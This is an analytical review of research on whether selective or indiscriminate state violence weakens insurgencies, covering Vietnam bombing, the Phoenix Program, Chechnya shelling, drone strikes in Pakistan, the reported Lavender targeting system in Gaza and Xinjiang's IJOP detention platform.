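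### Bombing and control of territory

In *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War*, Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas (2011) asked whether bombing helped the government gain control of hamlets. They combined pilots' reports of where they had attacked with monthly ratings of who controlled more than 10,000 hamlets from July to December 1969, on a scale from 1 (full government control) to 5 (full insurgent control).

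Hamlets under full insurgent control were attacked about ten times as often as hamlets under full government control, so comparing all bombed and unbombed hamlets would be misleading. Kocher and colleagues therefore compared hamlets that had started in the same category. Among those under moderate insurgent control in July, nearly 50% of the hamlets that were not bombed in September had become contested or government-controlled by December, compared with 39% of the bombed hamlets. Among those that started under full insurgent control, 74% of the bombed hamlets and 51% of the others were still under full insurgent control in December.

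Planners may have bombed places where they expected to lose ground anyway, so Kocher and colleagues used insurgent control in July and August as an instrument for bombing in September. Dell and Querubin object that earlier control probably affects later control apart from any effect of bombing. The size of the estimates partly supports this objection, since in one version bombing raises insurgent control by 9.2 points on a scale that only runs from 1 to 5.

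Kocher and colleagues also matched bombed hamlets with similar unbombed ones, which gave more believable results. Bombing made a contested hamlet about 8 percentage points more likely to be under moderate insurgent control in December. Matching can't remove unrecorded differences, and the biggest worry is ground fighting, which they couldn't measure directly. The rounding thresholds provide better evidence. The two studies agree on the direction of the effect, which is reassuring, although both rely heavily on the same advisers' reports.

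### The Phoenix Program

Vietnam-era bombs could not have singled out individuals even with perfect intelligence, but the Phoenix Program was supposed to. It pooled information from American and South Vietnamese police and military agencies to identify the Vietcong's secret agents in the villages, so that government forces could capture or kill them. Its files gave suspects' names, aliases, and dates and places of birth, with photographs and fingerprints where possible. By the end of the war, its list of suspects included 73,697 people, of whom 15,438 were dead.

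The database recorded the strength of the evidence against each suspect and what happened to them. From 1971, officials labelled a suspect "confirmed" if three independent sources, or one they considered irrefutable, had identified that person as a Vietcong agent. *How "Free" Is Free Riding in Civil Wars?* (Kalyvas and Kocher, 2007) compares what happened to confirmed and unconfirmed suspects from that year on.

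| Fate | Confirmed (8,079 people) | Unconfirmed (50,889 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Killed | 4.5% | 20.3% |
| Captured | 1.3% | 32.2% |
| Defected to the government | 0.2% | 15.3% |
| Still at large | 93.9% | 32.1% |

Unconfirmed suspects, against whom the government had the least evidence, were more than four times as likely to die as confirmed ones. The government was probably interested in the confirmed suspects too, since its files gave a current address for nearly 64% of them and for less than 1% of the unconfirmed. Kalyvas and Kocher conclude that most confirmed suspects were real agents, whose organization could hide them, while many of the unconfirmed were innocent people who had no such help and were easy to find. Knowing a suspect's address would also have been of little use if the Vietcong controlled the village.

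In German-occupied Greece, as in occupied Poland, staying out of the resistance was not always safer. Kalyvas and Kocher describe a former communist who had cut his links with the party. When he heard that a raid was coming, he stayed at home because he thought he had nothing to fear. The Germans executed him, while the people still working with the communists escaped.

The odds of being killed or captured, rather than staying at large, were about 26 times as high for unconfirmed suspects as for confirmed ones. To estimate how many of Phoenix's victims were innocent, Kalyvas and Kocher assume that the ratio of innocent people to real agents was also 26 times as high among unconfirmed suspects. They conclude that Phoenix killed or captured numerous civilians for every real agent. The database can't show whether that assumption is right. Kalyvas and Kocher themselves raise the possibility that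 Phoenix caught many genuine but junior agents and missed the senior ones. Part of the gap could also arise because informers had time to file a second and third report on suspects who stayed free for years, while suspects shot after a single tip remained unconfirmed.

The figures also cover only people on the list. Among them, suspects who were probably innocent faced a 53% risk of death or capture, compared with 6% for those who were probably guilty. Most South Vietnamese were never on the list, so an ordinary villager's risk from Phoenix was far lower than 53%, and the programme may still have made joining the Vietcong more dangerous than staying out. The records do show that a government can have a file on every suspect and still catch mostly those who don't know how to hide.

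### Russian artillery in Chechnya

Evidence from Chechnya, a mostly Muslim republic in southern Russia, points the other way. Russian troops re-entered it in October 1999, and from the spring of 2000 they fought small groups of insurgents based in its villages. In *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, Lyall (2009) examined 159 artillery strikes on populated places between June 2000 and December 2005. The strikes killed at least 265 people. The two Russian bases responsible shelled 73 of the 147 settlements within their range.

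Lyall argues that chance largely decided which villages were shelled. The base at Shali fired 71% of the strikes, mostly as "harassment and interdiction", a tactic in which gunners fire at random times and for varying periods, without any sign of the enemy, to make movement dangerous. At Khankala, the other base, the main causes were drunkenness and accidents. A Russian commander told a reporter that soldiers "get drunk as pigs, lob out a few shells, claim combat pay". Prosecutors charged some soldiers over such incidents, and villagers petitioned the authorities to stop the drunken firing. The strikes were spread evenly over the days of the week, and a village's population, poverty or altitude predicted shelling only slightly better than a coin toss.

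The gunners might still have been more likely to shell villages they considered hostile. Lyall therefore paired each shelled village with an unshelled one that resembled it in size, poverty, terrain and other lasting features, and in the number of insurgent attacks and Russian search operations over the previous 90 days. For instance, he paired Sharo-Argun, a village of 540 people where a strike killed one person on 5 June 2005, with Guni, which had 710 people. Both were very poor and in the same rebel commander's territory, and neither had seen an attack or a search in the previous 90 days.

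Lyall then compared the 90 days before each strike with the 90 days after it. In shelled villages, the average number of insurgent attacks fell from 2.11 to 1.50. In their partners it fell from 2.15 to 2.05. The effect of shelling is the difference between these two changes:

**(1.50 − 2.11) − (2.05 − 2.15) = −0.51 attacks**

This is a drop of about 24%. Across all the strikes, that is about 81 fewer attacks, with a 95% range of 28 to 136, and the result is similar when Grozny, the capital, is excluded. Strikes that killed or wounded people were also followed by fewer attacks, which counts against the idea that deaths produce immediate revenge.

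Lyall's main explanation is that shelling turns villagers against the insurgents, who evidently can't protect them and whose presence puts them in danger. Villagers may then press the insurgents to stop attacking. But if the shelling really was random, restraining the insurgents would not have made a village safer, so villagers should have had nothing to gain from trying. They may have believed otherwise, or the shelling may have worked more simply, by making it harder for insurgents to move around.

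Another reason to be careful with the result is that it covers only three months. Lyall chose this period because estimates of this kind become less reliable as other events intervene, and because theories of escalation predict a quick response. Chechen custom obliges people to avenge their relatives, and Lyall expects them to do so immediately, but a grieving family might well wait for a better opportunity.

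Villagers might also take revenge elsewhere, which would be displacement. Someone who fears bringing more fire on their own village has a reason to join a group in another district. Lyall replies that most insurgents fought close to home, where they had the best information, and that random shelling gave them no way of knowing which villages would be safer. That makes displacement less likely but doesn't rule it out, particularly over several years. Villagers might also respond differently to random fire than to deliberate punishment, for which they can blame a particular unit or commander. The study can't test this because its design depends on shelling that was close to random.

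### What could reconcile the results

Kocher and colleagues point out that their study measures insurgent control, while Lyall's measures insurgent attacks. Insurgents who fully control a village have nobody there to attack, so a fall in attacks can mean that they are winning. This is a fair warning about Lyall's result, but it can't fully explain why the two studies disagree, because Dell and Querubin also looked at attacks and found that bombing probably increased them.

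Lyall's short time window isn't enough to explain the disagreement either, because security in Vietnam was already worse in the quarter after a grade came out. The average level of bombing in that quarter lowered a hamlet's chance of being in the more secure of two groups by 19 percentage points.

The amounts of bombing and shelling don't fit the theory that moderate violence provokes people and extreme violence crushes them. American forces used about 500 pounds of explosives for every resident of South Vietnam, while the average strike in Lyall's study of Chechnya killed fewer than two people. If the amount were decisive, the results should have been the reverse. The theory fits better if it includes all the violence Chechens suffered, since the war killed an estimated 15,000 to 25,000 civilians and Russian sweeps of villages often ended in disappearances. By 2005 the insurgents had shrunk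 from perhaps 10,000 or more fighters to between 500 and 750, but artillery was only one of many possible causes.

The most plausible explanation may be the difference between the two insurgencies, as Kocher and colleagues also suggest. In the spring of 2000 the Chechen insurgents were organized mainly by village, in 70 to 80 groups of 10 to 25 fighters. Neighbours and relatives could pressure such groups. The Vietcong had a party hierarchy and support from North Vietnam, so villagers had little hope of getting them to leave, and a squad that suffered losses could get help from outside. However, this explanation is fitted to two cases after the fact, and nobody has tested it across many wars.

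There is also some evidence from Vietnam on harassment fire, the tactic that Russian gunners used at Shali. Dell and Querubin compared hamlets on either side of the boundary between the US Marines' region and the US Army's. The army relied on heavy firepower, including a great deal of harassment fire. The marines placed small units in villages, worked with local forces and built schools and clinics. On the marines' side there were fewer armed Vietcong and fewer attacks, although the Vietcong's political network was just as active. The comparison covers only 302 hamlets and can't separate the effect of the artillery from the effects of the marines' work in the villages, so it shows at most that a strategy that included harassment fire did worse than one that mostly avoided it.

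People's reactions may also depend on who did the killing. *Who Takes the Blame?* (Condra and Shapiro 2012) studied violence in Iraq from 2004 to 2009. Insurgent attacks in an area tended to increase after the American-led coalition killed civilians there and to fall after insurgents did. Existing loyalties affected both reactions. Killings by insurgents did not reduce attacks in Sunni areas, where the insurgency was most popular, and killings by the coalition did not increase them in mixed areas. The effects may not have lasted long. Dell and Querubin cite an earlier paper by Condra and others, which found that civilian deaths caused by counterinsurgents were followed by more violence over six weeks to six months in Afghanistan, but not in Iraq.

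Condra and Shapiro's explanation is that civilians choose which side to give information to. People became less willing to report insurgents after the coalition killed their neighbours, and more willing after insurgents killed them. If they are right, a government that bombs a village can lose the tips it needs to punish the right people next time.

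## Surveillance and targeted killing in Pakistan, Syria and Gaza

Governments can now intercept calls, read messages and watch a village from a drone for weeks, so they no longer depend on neighbours' tips to learn who belongs to an insurgency. If armies punish whole villages mainly to save resources, as Kalyvas argued, these tools should make state violence more selective. Whether selective violence then weakens armed groups is less clear, and most of the evidence on that comes from American drone strikes in Pakistan.

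### Internet access and killings in Syria

In *Repression Technology*, Gohdes (2020) asked whether the Syrian government killed more selectively in places where people could get online. The government controlled the networks, so it could leave a district connected and monitor it, or cut it off. Gohdes describes this as a trade-off in the Hertie School's *The connection between internet accessibility and state violence*. A shutdown makes it harder for the opposition to organize, but deprives the government of information about whom to target. That information is especially useful in areas the government does not fully control.

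The data come from lists of the dead kept by groups that documented the war. One victim may appear on several lists, with the name spelled differently on each. Record linkage compares names, dates and places of death and merges the entries that probably describe the same person. Without it, researchers would count the best-documented killings two or three times.

Many entries include a short description of how the person died. Gohdes coded a sample of these by hand as targeted or untargeted. A note that soldiers shot a man after checking his papers would suggest a targeted killing, while a note that a shell hit a market would suggest an untargeted one. Gohdes then used the sample to train a text classifier, software that learns which words go with which category. The classifier sorted the rest, more than 60,000 records of killings by the government between June 2013 and April 2015.

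A larger share of the killings were targeted rather than indiscriminate where internet access was better. This correlation could have a common cause. The government may have cut connections in places it was about to shell, or in rebel-held towns where it could not have arrested anyone anyway.

"Targeted" also means only that the killers picked out a particular person, who may not have been an opponent. In the deterrence formula, better information raises selectivity only if the people the government singles out are mostly real opponents, and a description of a death seldom shows whether the victim was one. The study is evidence that surveillance changes how a state kills, but it does not measure how the opposition responded, so it leaves open whether Syrians in connected districts became less willing to rebel.

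### Mobile phones and insurgent attacks in Iraq

Mobile phones could have helped either side in the Iraq war. Good Authority's *Will cell phones help insurgents or the regimes they oppose?* explains that insurgents used them to coordinate, monitor their subordinates and set off bombs. But the more they talked, the more there was to intercept, and intercepted calls helped American forces find Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of al-Qaida in Iraq. Phones also let civilians report insurgents without being seen talking to soldiers.

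*Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?* (Shapiro and Weidmann 2015) compares the growth of Iraq's mobile network between 2004 and 2009 with records of violence. Insurgent attacks fell as coverage expanded, both across districts and in the smaller areas served by individual towers. Phone companies may have preferred to build where they expected violence to fall, which would produce the same pattern. Comparing small areas before and after they gained coverage makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The study also doesn't separate how much of the fall came from interception and how much from tips.

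Shapiro and Siegel note in *Coordination and security* that insurgents in Afghanistan and India made attacks on mobile communications a central part of their campaigns. Insurgents in Iraq instead threatened companies that did too little to keep the network running. If Shapiro and Weidmann are right, the Iraqi insurgents were protecting a network that hurt them.

### Drones over Waziristan

The Federally Administered Tribal Areas (FATA) were seven districts on Pakistan's border with Afghanistan, home to about three million people. The Pakistani state had little presence there. Al-Qaida's leaders took refuge there after 2001, alongside the Pakistani Taliban, who wanted to overthrow Pakistan's government, and the Haqqani network, which fought in Afghanistan. The United States had no troops on the ground, and from 2004 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) used drones instead. Strikes were rare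 at first, became much more frequent from 2008, and peaked at 122 in 2010.

An outside power with no one on the ground would normally lack the information to punish selectively. Johnston and Sarbahi suggest in *The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan* that drones changed this, because they let the United States collect information and punish individuals from the air.

In 2008 the United States greatly expanded its surveillance of Pakistan's Federally Administered Tribal Areas (FATA), with covert help from Pakistani intelligence. In *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence*, Mir and Moore (2019) compared the parts of FATA where Pakistan allowed American drones to fly with the parts where it did not, before and after the programme began. In the year before the programme, the area open to drones had about 21 insurgent attacks and 100 casualties a month. The programme was associated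 with 9 to 13 fewer attacks a month, a drop of roughly half, and 51 to 86 fewer casualties.

The strikes themselves did too little damage to explain the whole fall. Mir and Moore attribute much of it to insurgents changing how they lived because they expected to be hit, which made them worse at fighting.

An attack requires people to meet, carry explosives and receive orders, and a drone overhead makes each of these dangerous. Captured documents show that Osama bin Laden advised al-Qaida members not to leave their safe houses on clear days, when drones could see best. Leaders gave up phones and radios, stopped attending meetings and were out of contact with their men for months at a time. Mir adds in *The U.S. drone war in Pakistan revisited* that leaders and fighters suspected one another of spying for the drone programme, which helped to split their organizations, and that the strain led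 to desertions. The Stasi's informers had a similar effect on East German dissidents, but militants in Waziristan could be killed within hours of making a mistake.

Insurgents could not tell whether a drone was following them in particular. Fear was so widespread that a few hundred strikes could constrain many more people than they killed.

Comparing neighbouring areas can overstate the benefit, however, because militants may move from one to the other. If they left Waziristan and carried out three attacks a month in the comparison area instead, attacks would fall by three in Waziristan and rise by three in the comparison area. The comparison would show a benefit of six fewer attacks a month, although the total had not changed. Mir and Moore also counted only violence inside the tribal areas, so their estimate leaves out attacks in Karachi or Kabul.

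Johnston and Sarbahi checked for this kind of displacement, using weekly data on the seven districts from January 2007 to September 2011, a total of 1,729 observations. Districts averaged 0.88 terrorist attacks a week overall and 0.68 in weeks with a drone strike, about 23% fewer. Attacks did not increase within 150 kilometres of the districts that drones struck, on either side of the border, and they fell within 25 kilometres.

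The drone campaign grew because violence was rising, so comparing quiet years with violent ones would make the strikes look harmful. Johnston and Sarbahi relied instead on the timing of strikes from one week to the next, which they argue was close to random. A strike could be delayed, for example, because clouds hid the target, the nearest drone was unarmed, or a particular official was not at work. Their argument seems reasonable, but strikes also depend on what the militants are doing. A group that is moving house or holding a meeting is easier to hit and may not have planned an attack that week anyway.

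They found no reliable effect after the week of the strike. A group that hides for a few days and then carries out its planned attack has lost very little. Mir and Moore's results suggest that the programme had a more lasting effect than any single strike, as one would expect if the constant presence of drones caused most of the effect.

Mir argues that such results require the attacker to know the civilian population well enough to pick out people hiding in it, and to act before the information is out of date. In Yemen, where surveillance was patchy until 2013 and the local government could offer little help, the United States struggled with both.

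### Strikes that hit and strikes that missed

Drone strikes that kill a group's leader may do less good than strikes he survives. Rigterink (2020), in *The Wane of Command*, compared strikes that killed their target with strikes that did not. Some missiles hit a house the leader had just left or had not yet reached, and some only wounded him. Whether a strike killed the leader was therefore mostly luck, which makes this a natural experiment.

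Press reports were an unreliable guide to who was a leader, because American officials have a reason to exaggerate the importance of people they have killed. Of the 137 strikes on supposed leaders in news-based records, Rigterink kept only the 45 whose targets also appear as leaders in a Stanford University project that profiles militant groups independently of the strikes. Fifteen of these strikes killed their target and 30 missed. The groups that lost a leader had been no more or less violent beforehand than the groups whose leader survived. Hits became more common over the years, so the analysis adjusts for time.

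Groups carried out more attacks after a hit than after a miss. The difference was statistically significant in the second, third and sixth months, when attacks were 48%, 70% and 53% higher. After a miss, a group averaged about seven attacks a month.

Rigterink attributes the attacks to a loss of control within the group. Leaders often restrain their men because they have learned that some kinds of violence reduce public support for the group. A new leader has less authority, and his predecessor's death gives him good reason to limit contact with his men. Rigterink found little support for anger as an explanation. If civilian deaths had driven people to join, strikes that killed civilians should have led to more attacks, but they did not.

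Several patterns fit this. After a hit, attacks on civilians and unclaimed attacks increased. Groups were more likely to splinter or fight among themselves, and the effect was stronger in groups tightly run from the centre. But attacks on military targets and claimed attacks also increased, so revenge or a wish to show strength may have played some part.

The result depends heavily on which groups count as al-Qaida. Rigterink includes attacks by its branches abroad because leaders in Pakistan tried to direct them. During the period studied, al-Qaida proper carried out 30 attacks, while its branch in the Arabian Peninsula carried out 907 and its branch in Iraq 637. The effect disappears if the count includes only al-Qaida proper and its Indian branch, and Rigterink acknowledges that readers who prefer this narrower definition may have to conclude that killing leaders made no difference to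 the number of attacks. With only 15 successful strikes, this dependence on the definition is a serious limitation.

Rigterink's findings are also compatible with Mir and Moore's. Rigterink compares only months in which a drone fired at a group's leader, so any general fear of drones or anger about them cancels out of the comparison. Surveillance may well have reduced violence in Waziristan while the deaths of particular leaders increased it elsewhere. If Rigterink is right about the cause, the same broken communications that hampered local attacks also made it harder for leaders to stop attacks they didn't want.

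### The search for angry recruits

None of these studies counts recruits, and Johnston and Sarbahi say their data cannot be used to do so. Critics of the drone campaign had long argued that it created more militants than it killed. The best statistical support for that argument comes from a study that uses wind as an instrumental variable.

Drones fly badly in strong gusts, and Mahmood and Jetter (2019), in *Military Intervention via Drone Strikes*, found fewer strikes in Pakistan on windy days between 2006 and 2016. They argue that wind has no other way of influencing terrorism over the following days. In support, they found that wind was unrelated to terrorist attacks and Pakistani army operations on the same day. An ordinary comparison of days with and without strikes showed no relationship with later terrorism, but when they used only the variation in strikes due to wind, they found that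 strikes increased terrorism. The published version, *Gone with the wind* (Mahmood and Jetter 2023), attributes up to 19% of all terrorist attacks in Pakistan during those years, and more than 3,000 deaths, to drone strikes.

Their evidence on motives is less direct. Anti-American protests and Google searches for terms such as "jihad" and "Taliban video" increased after strikes. Those searches may indicate sympathy, but people also look things up because they are in the news. Joining an armed group is a much bigger step than protesting or searching online.

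*Comment on "Gone with the Wind"* reproduced every result and found that the main findings held up in four further checks, so a coding error is unlikely. The size of the effect is harder to believe. According to the working paper, one strike causes more than four extra attacks a day over the next week. For 420 strikes, that comes to nearly 12,000 attacks (4 × 7 × 420 = 11,760). The same paper attributes 16% of all attacks to the strikes, which would imply more than 73,000 attacks in total, or about 18 a day for eleven years. Johnston and Sarbahi's figures for the tribal areas, where the militants were based, imply about six attacks a week.

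| Study | What it compares | Where it counts attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mir and Moore | Areas with and without drone flights, before and after the programme began | Tribal areas | 9 to 13 fewer a month |
| Johnston and Sarbahi | Weeks with and without strikes | Tribal areas and up to 150 km around them | About 23% fewer, in the same week only |
| Rigterink | Strikes that killed a leader and strikes that missed | Worldwide | 48% to 70% more in three of six months |
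| Mahmood and Jetter | Calm days and windy days | All of Pakistan | Up to 19% of all attacks due to strikes |

The studies that found less violence counted attacks close to the strikes, while those that found more counted attacks over a much larger area. Militants who could no longer operate in Waziristan may have moved to distant cities, which could explain both results without any backlash. The other possible explanation is backlash, in which anger at the strikes led people in those cities to join the militants.

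*Do U.S. Drone Strikes Cause Blowback?* (2018), by the political scientist Aqil Shah, draws on interviews with 167 well-informed adults from North Waziristan, the district with the most strikes. It also uses interviews with terrorism experts and a police survey of 500 detained terrorists in the southern province of Sindh. Shah wrote in Lawfare that he found no evidence of a direct link between drone strikes and militant recruitment, either in the tribal areas or in Pakistan as a whole.

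The detainees are the most useful evidence here because Sindh, whose capital is Karachi, is far from the strikes. If news of the strikes was radicalizing people around the country, some of them should have turned up in Sindh's jails. Prisoners had little reason to hide anger at the United States, and blaming its drones would have been a convenient excuse.

The interviews are weaker evidence. In an earlier paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2016), based on the first 147 interviews, Shah explains that an army offensive in June 2014 made it possible to reach people from North Waziristan. Residents who had just come under the army's control might not have felt free to defend its enemies, and anyone who had joined the militants was unlikely to be available for interview. Tahir and Ahmad also dispute the assumptions behind Shah's argument. Still, a 2011 survey by a local organization is consistent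 with the interviews. Across the tribal areas, 63% of respondents thought that drone strikes were never justified, but support for the strikes was highest in North Waziristan.

Mir interviewed surviving mid-level members of al-Qaida and the Pakistani Taliban, and their accounts are consistent with Shah's conclusion. They described shortages of men rather than a stream of angry volunteers. The groups had trouble using the volunteers who did come, because any of them might have been a spy. The danger of joining and the groups' wariness of strangers could explain how a strike can anger many people without producing many fighters.

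Civilians in the area lived with the same drones. From 2008 the CIA carried out some "signature strikes", choosing targets because they behaved like militants, without specific intelligence about who they were. One well-known study estimated that civilians made up 32% of those killed by drones in Pakistan between 2004 and 2010. Rigterink doubts this and other estimates because US officials tended to assume that every dead man of military age was a militant, while the Pakistani press often printed high civilian counts without evidence.

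Researchers used 12 billion phone records to study how whole communities in Yemen reacted to strikes. According to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Hidden Costs of Precision*, the strikes changed how civilians moved and caused large spikes in calls, which the researchers connect with "anticipatory fear". The fear that disrupts an armed group therefore also affects people who have nothing to do with it. In the deterrence formula, this fear is a harm that people suffer even if they stay quiet, and it makes the strikes less selective than a count of the dead suggests.

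### The Lavender system in Gaza

In Pakistan, the United States targeted a few hundred al-Qaida members and some larger local groups. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, Israel set out to destroy Hamas, which had tens of thousands of members in Gaza, one of the most crowded places in the world. Israel reportedly used AI to find those members.

The main account is *‘Lavender’* (Abraham 2024), an investigation for the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call. It relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war. They described a system, Lavender, that scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller group. The software had learned from data about known members and looked for similar people. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing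 phones every few months raised a person's score.

The officers said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. Fortune (2024) notes that before the war, the army had reserved this kind of assassination for senior figures. During the war, it extended the practice to the most junior members, and in the first weeks it relied on Lavender almost completely.

According to the officers, the army approved this after checking a sample of several hundred names by hand and finding that about 90% were affiliated with Hamas. An error rate of 10% across the whole list would mean that about 3,700 people were wrongly included. The system sometimes mistakenly flagged police officers, civil defence workers and militants' relatives because they communicated in similar ways to militants, and it flagged some people because they had inherited a militant's old phone. The number of names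 also depended on the cut-off score, which officers said the army changed.

Human review did little to correct this. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women. Another programme, called Where's Daddy?, alerted the army when a targeted man entered his family home, because that was the easiest place to find him. For junior targets the army often used unguided bombs, which can destroy a whole building, to save its more expensive ones.

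The officers also said that in the first weeks the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. These were upper limits, and many strikes must have killed fewer. But the limits matter more for selectivity than the error rate does. If the software identifies a militant correctly but the bomb also kills 15 other people, 94% of the dead are people the army did not mean to punish.

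Israel's use of Lavender and Where's Daddy? in Gaza is an important exception to the idea that better information makes violence selective. With these systems, the army knew whom to look for and when they were at home. According to the officers, it used this knowledge to attack many more people, in places where their families would die with them. Easier identification can lead a government to spare bystanders or to lengthen its list of targets, depending on the rules it sets.

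The Israeli military denies most of this. In a statement the Guardian published in *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it said it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* quotes the military as calling Lavender "simply a database" for cross-checking intelligence. The military said that analysts must examine each target independently, and that it weighs the expected harm to civilians before every strike.

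Some of the disagreement may be about words, since a database that ranks people by the likelihood that they are militants could fit both descriptions, but the dispute over human review is about facts. Elliott (2024) compares the two accounts in *Expedient or Reckless?*. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, says that outsiders cannot fully check the claims unless the military opens its systems to them, but that the evidence so far suggests Israel used AI more for speed than for accuracy. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) is harsher, finding that four digital tools the Israeli military was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

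### Hamas's losses and recruits

In January 2025, after fifteen months of war, Antony Blinken, then the US secretary of state, said that by American estimates Hamas had recruited almost as many fighters as it had lost. Later that month, two congressional sources briefed on US intelligence told Reuters that Hamas had gained between 10,000 and 15,000 members since the war began and that a similar number had died. Many of the recruits were young and untrained, and Hamas used them for simple guard duties.

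Israel claimed at the time to have killed about 20,000 fighters. In August 2025, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on a classified Israeli intelligence database that, as of May, listed about 8,900 members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad as dead or probably dead. The Israeli military disputed the figures. A list of named people will miss some of the dead, so the true number could be much higher. Even Hamas's losses are therefore uncertain by a factor of about two, and the recruitment figures are probably less reliable, since they come from intelligence whose methods nobody has published.

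If the American estimates are roughly right, Hamas replaced most of its dead fighters, though with less skilled recruits. That is a worse result for Israel than Mir's interviews would suggest. The estimates are not evidence that Lavender caused it, because AI targeting was only one part of a war that affected everybody in Gaza at once. Over the same months, Israel also invaded on the ground, destroyed much of the housing, forced most of the population from their homes and restricted food supplies. Any of these could have driven people to join Hamas. People may also have joined for wages or protection, since Hamas had been the government and there were few other sources of either.

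The losses are equally hard to attribute to AI. Israeli soldiers killed many fighters in ground combat, and Israel found some senior commanders through older kinds of intelligence. The army reportedly relied on Lavender most in the first weeks of the war, but the recruitment figures cover fifteen months. Israel also didn't fight the same war without AI in any part of Gaza, so researchers have no comparison case.

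If the army did score people and attack those above a cut-off, and if it released the scores, researchers might get better evidence. They could compare families and neighbourhoods just above the cut-off with those just below it, much as Dell and Querubin did with hamlet grades in Vietnam.

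## Predictive policing and mass detention in Xinjiang

Xinjiang, in the far north-west of China, has about 26 million people. About 45% are Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people who speak a Turkic language, and 42% belong to China's Han majority. From 2017 the authorities detained Uyghurs and other Muslims on a very large scale. They identified many of the detainees with a police database, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP). Like Lavender in Gaza, the IJOP used data about everyday life to produce long lists of names, but the people on its lists faced detention, whereas those on Lavender's faced bombing.

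Much of what outsiders know about the platform comes from the phone app that officers use with it. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy in early 2018, had a Berlin security company reverse engineer it, and published the findings in *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The researchers had no password and never connected to the central servers, so they learned what tasks the app gives officers but not how the central system weighs its data. Leaked Communist Party documents provide some of the missing information. The UN human rights office, OHCHR (2022), judged a number of these documents very likely to be authentic and also interviewed 40 people with first-hand knowledge of the region.

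### From an alert to an arrest

The platform files all its data on a person under their national identity number. Some of the data comes in automatically from sources such as street cameras, checkpoints, petrol stations and devices that log nearby phones. At some checkpoints, gates secretly record the serial numbers of phones as people walk through. Officials collect the rest, often on visits to people's homes. The app prompts them to enter details such as a person's blood type, height and car colour.

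Since July 2016 drivers have had to swipe an identity card to buy petrol, while a camera reads the number plate. If the buyer isn't the car's registered owner, the platform sends an alert to an officer's phone. The officer investigates, picks a reason from a menu, and records whether the person seems suspicious. Unusual electricity use also leads to a visit from an officer. The menu of reasons for it includes buying a new appliance, renovating, and having "no explanation", which marks the resident as suspicious.

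The platform also flags people whose phones have dropped off the network, who have left their registered home area without permission, or who have stayed abroad "for too long". The app lists 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp. Some people come under investigation only because a relative has gone abroad or started using a new phone number.

According to Human Rights Watch, much of the platform seems to work through simple "if A, then B" rules. The state-owned contractor that built it announced in 2016 that it would use big data to predict terrorism, but it is unclear whether the central system does anything so advanced. The known rules mostly pick out irregularities, which usually have innocent causes.

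A flag can also restrict people who are not in detention. When someone on the list passes a checkpoint, the app can prompt officers to collect information, hold the person for questioning or arrest them immediately. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim moved freely for a week after his release from a detention centre, until an alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall. The police told him that the list changed every day and that he had better stay at home.

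Local officials decide who goes to a camp. The Party instructs them to choose a measure, from monitoring to criminal detention, and to treat people with more serious tags more harshly. The app scores officials on how well they carry out their tasks, and the authorities have detained officials they considered disloyal. Clearing a suspect could therefore be riskier for an official than detaining an innocent person.

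### One week in June 2017

The Autonomous Regional Party Committee, which runs Xinjiang, reported the platform's results in secret bulletins. Its *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017) covers the week of 19 to 25 June in four prefectures in southern Xinjiang, where most people are Uyghurs. The platform flagged 24,412 "suspicious persons" there that week.

| What happened to them | People | Share of those flagged |
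|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64% |
| Put under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Criminally detained | 706 | 3% |
| "Temporarily unable to be detained" | 5,508 | 23% |
| Not accounted for | 419 | 2% |

People sent for "education and training" were held in guarded camps. None of the former detainees OHCHR interviewed was free to leave or saw a lawyer, and their detention generally lasted between two and 18 months.

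Officials locked up 89% of the 18,485 people who remain after excluding those they couldn't detain and those the bulletin doesn't account for. Even if officers cleared all 419 people in the unexplained cases, their checks rejected fewer than one flag in fifty. These figures cover one week of an intense campaign and may not be typical. But ICIJ's *Uighur repression ‘turbocharged by technology,’ confidential documents show* reports that the platform had also flagged the people on a list of about 2,000 detainees from Aksu, one of the four prefectures.

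The officials who wrote the bulletin knew the data had problems. Some of the people flagged had moved away, some had phones registered in someone else's name, and some were dead but other people were still using their documents. The officials called people who were hard to check "risks within risks" and ordered more searches, rather than concluding that the flags were unreliable. Other flags were weak even when the data was correct. *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2017) lists at least 4,122 people for having opened and closed an account at least three times with the same identity card.

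The Chinese government reported in 2019 that it had arrested 12,995 terrorists in Xinjiang since 2014. In this one week, officials in just four prefectures sent more people than that to education and training. The government describes the centres as places for people who had committed minor offences or come under the influence of extremism, which it defines very broadly. One official list of 75 signs of extremism includes having a big beard and suddenly giving up alcohol and tobacco.

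Leaked police files from Konasheher, a county in southern Xinjiang, suggest that about 12.5% of ethnic-minority adults there were in some form of detention in 2018. If 0.5% of these adults were organizing against the government and the police caught all of them, only 4% of the detainees would be real opponents (0.5 ÷ 12.5). In the deterrence formula, q1 would be 100% and q0 about 12%, so opposing the government would still be far more dangerous than staying quiet. If the flags were unrelated to opposition, however, q1 and q0 would both be 12.5%, and detention would deter nobody. The actual values presumably lie between these two cases, but nobody knows how many real opponents there were or how many of them avoided detention.

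People also struggled to work out how to stay safe. A former resident told Human Rights Watch that people were frightened because they didn't know which apps or files the police considered illegal. Many others said they had stopped saying anything of substance to relatives and neighbours. Such fear can prevent organizing even when the police don't know who the organizers are.

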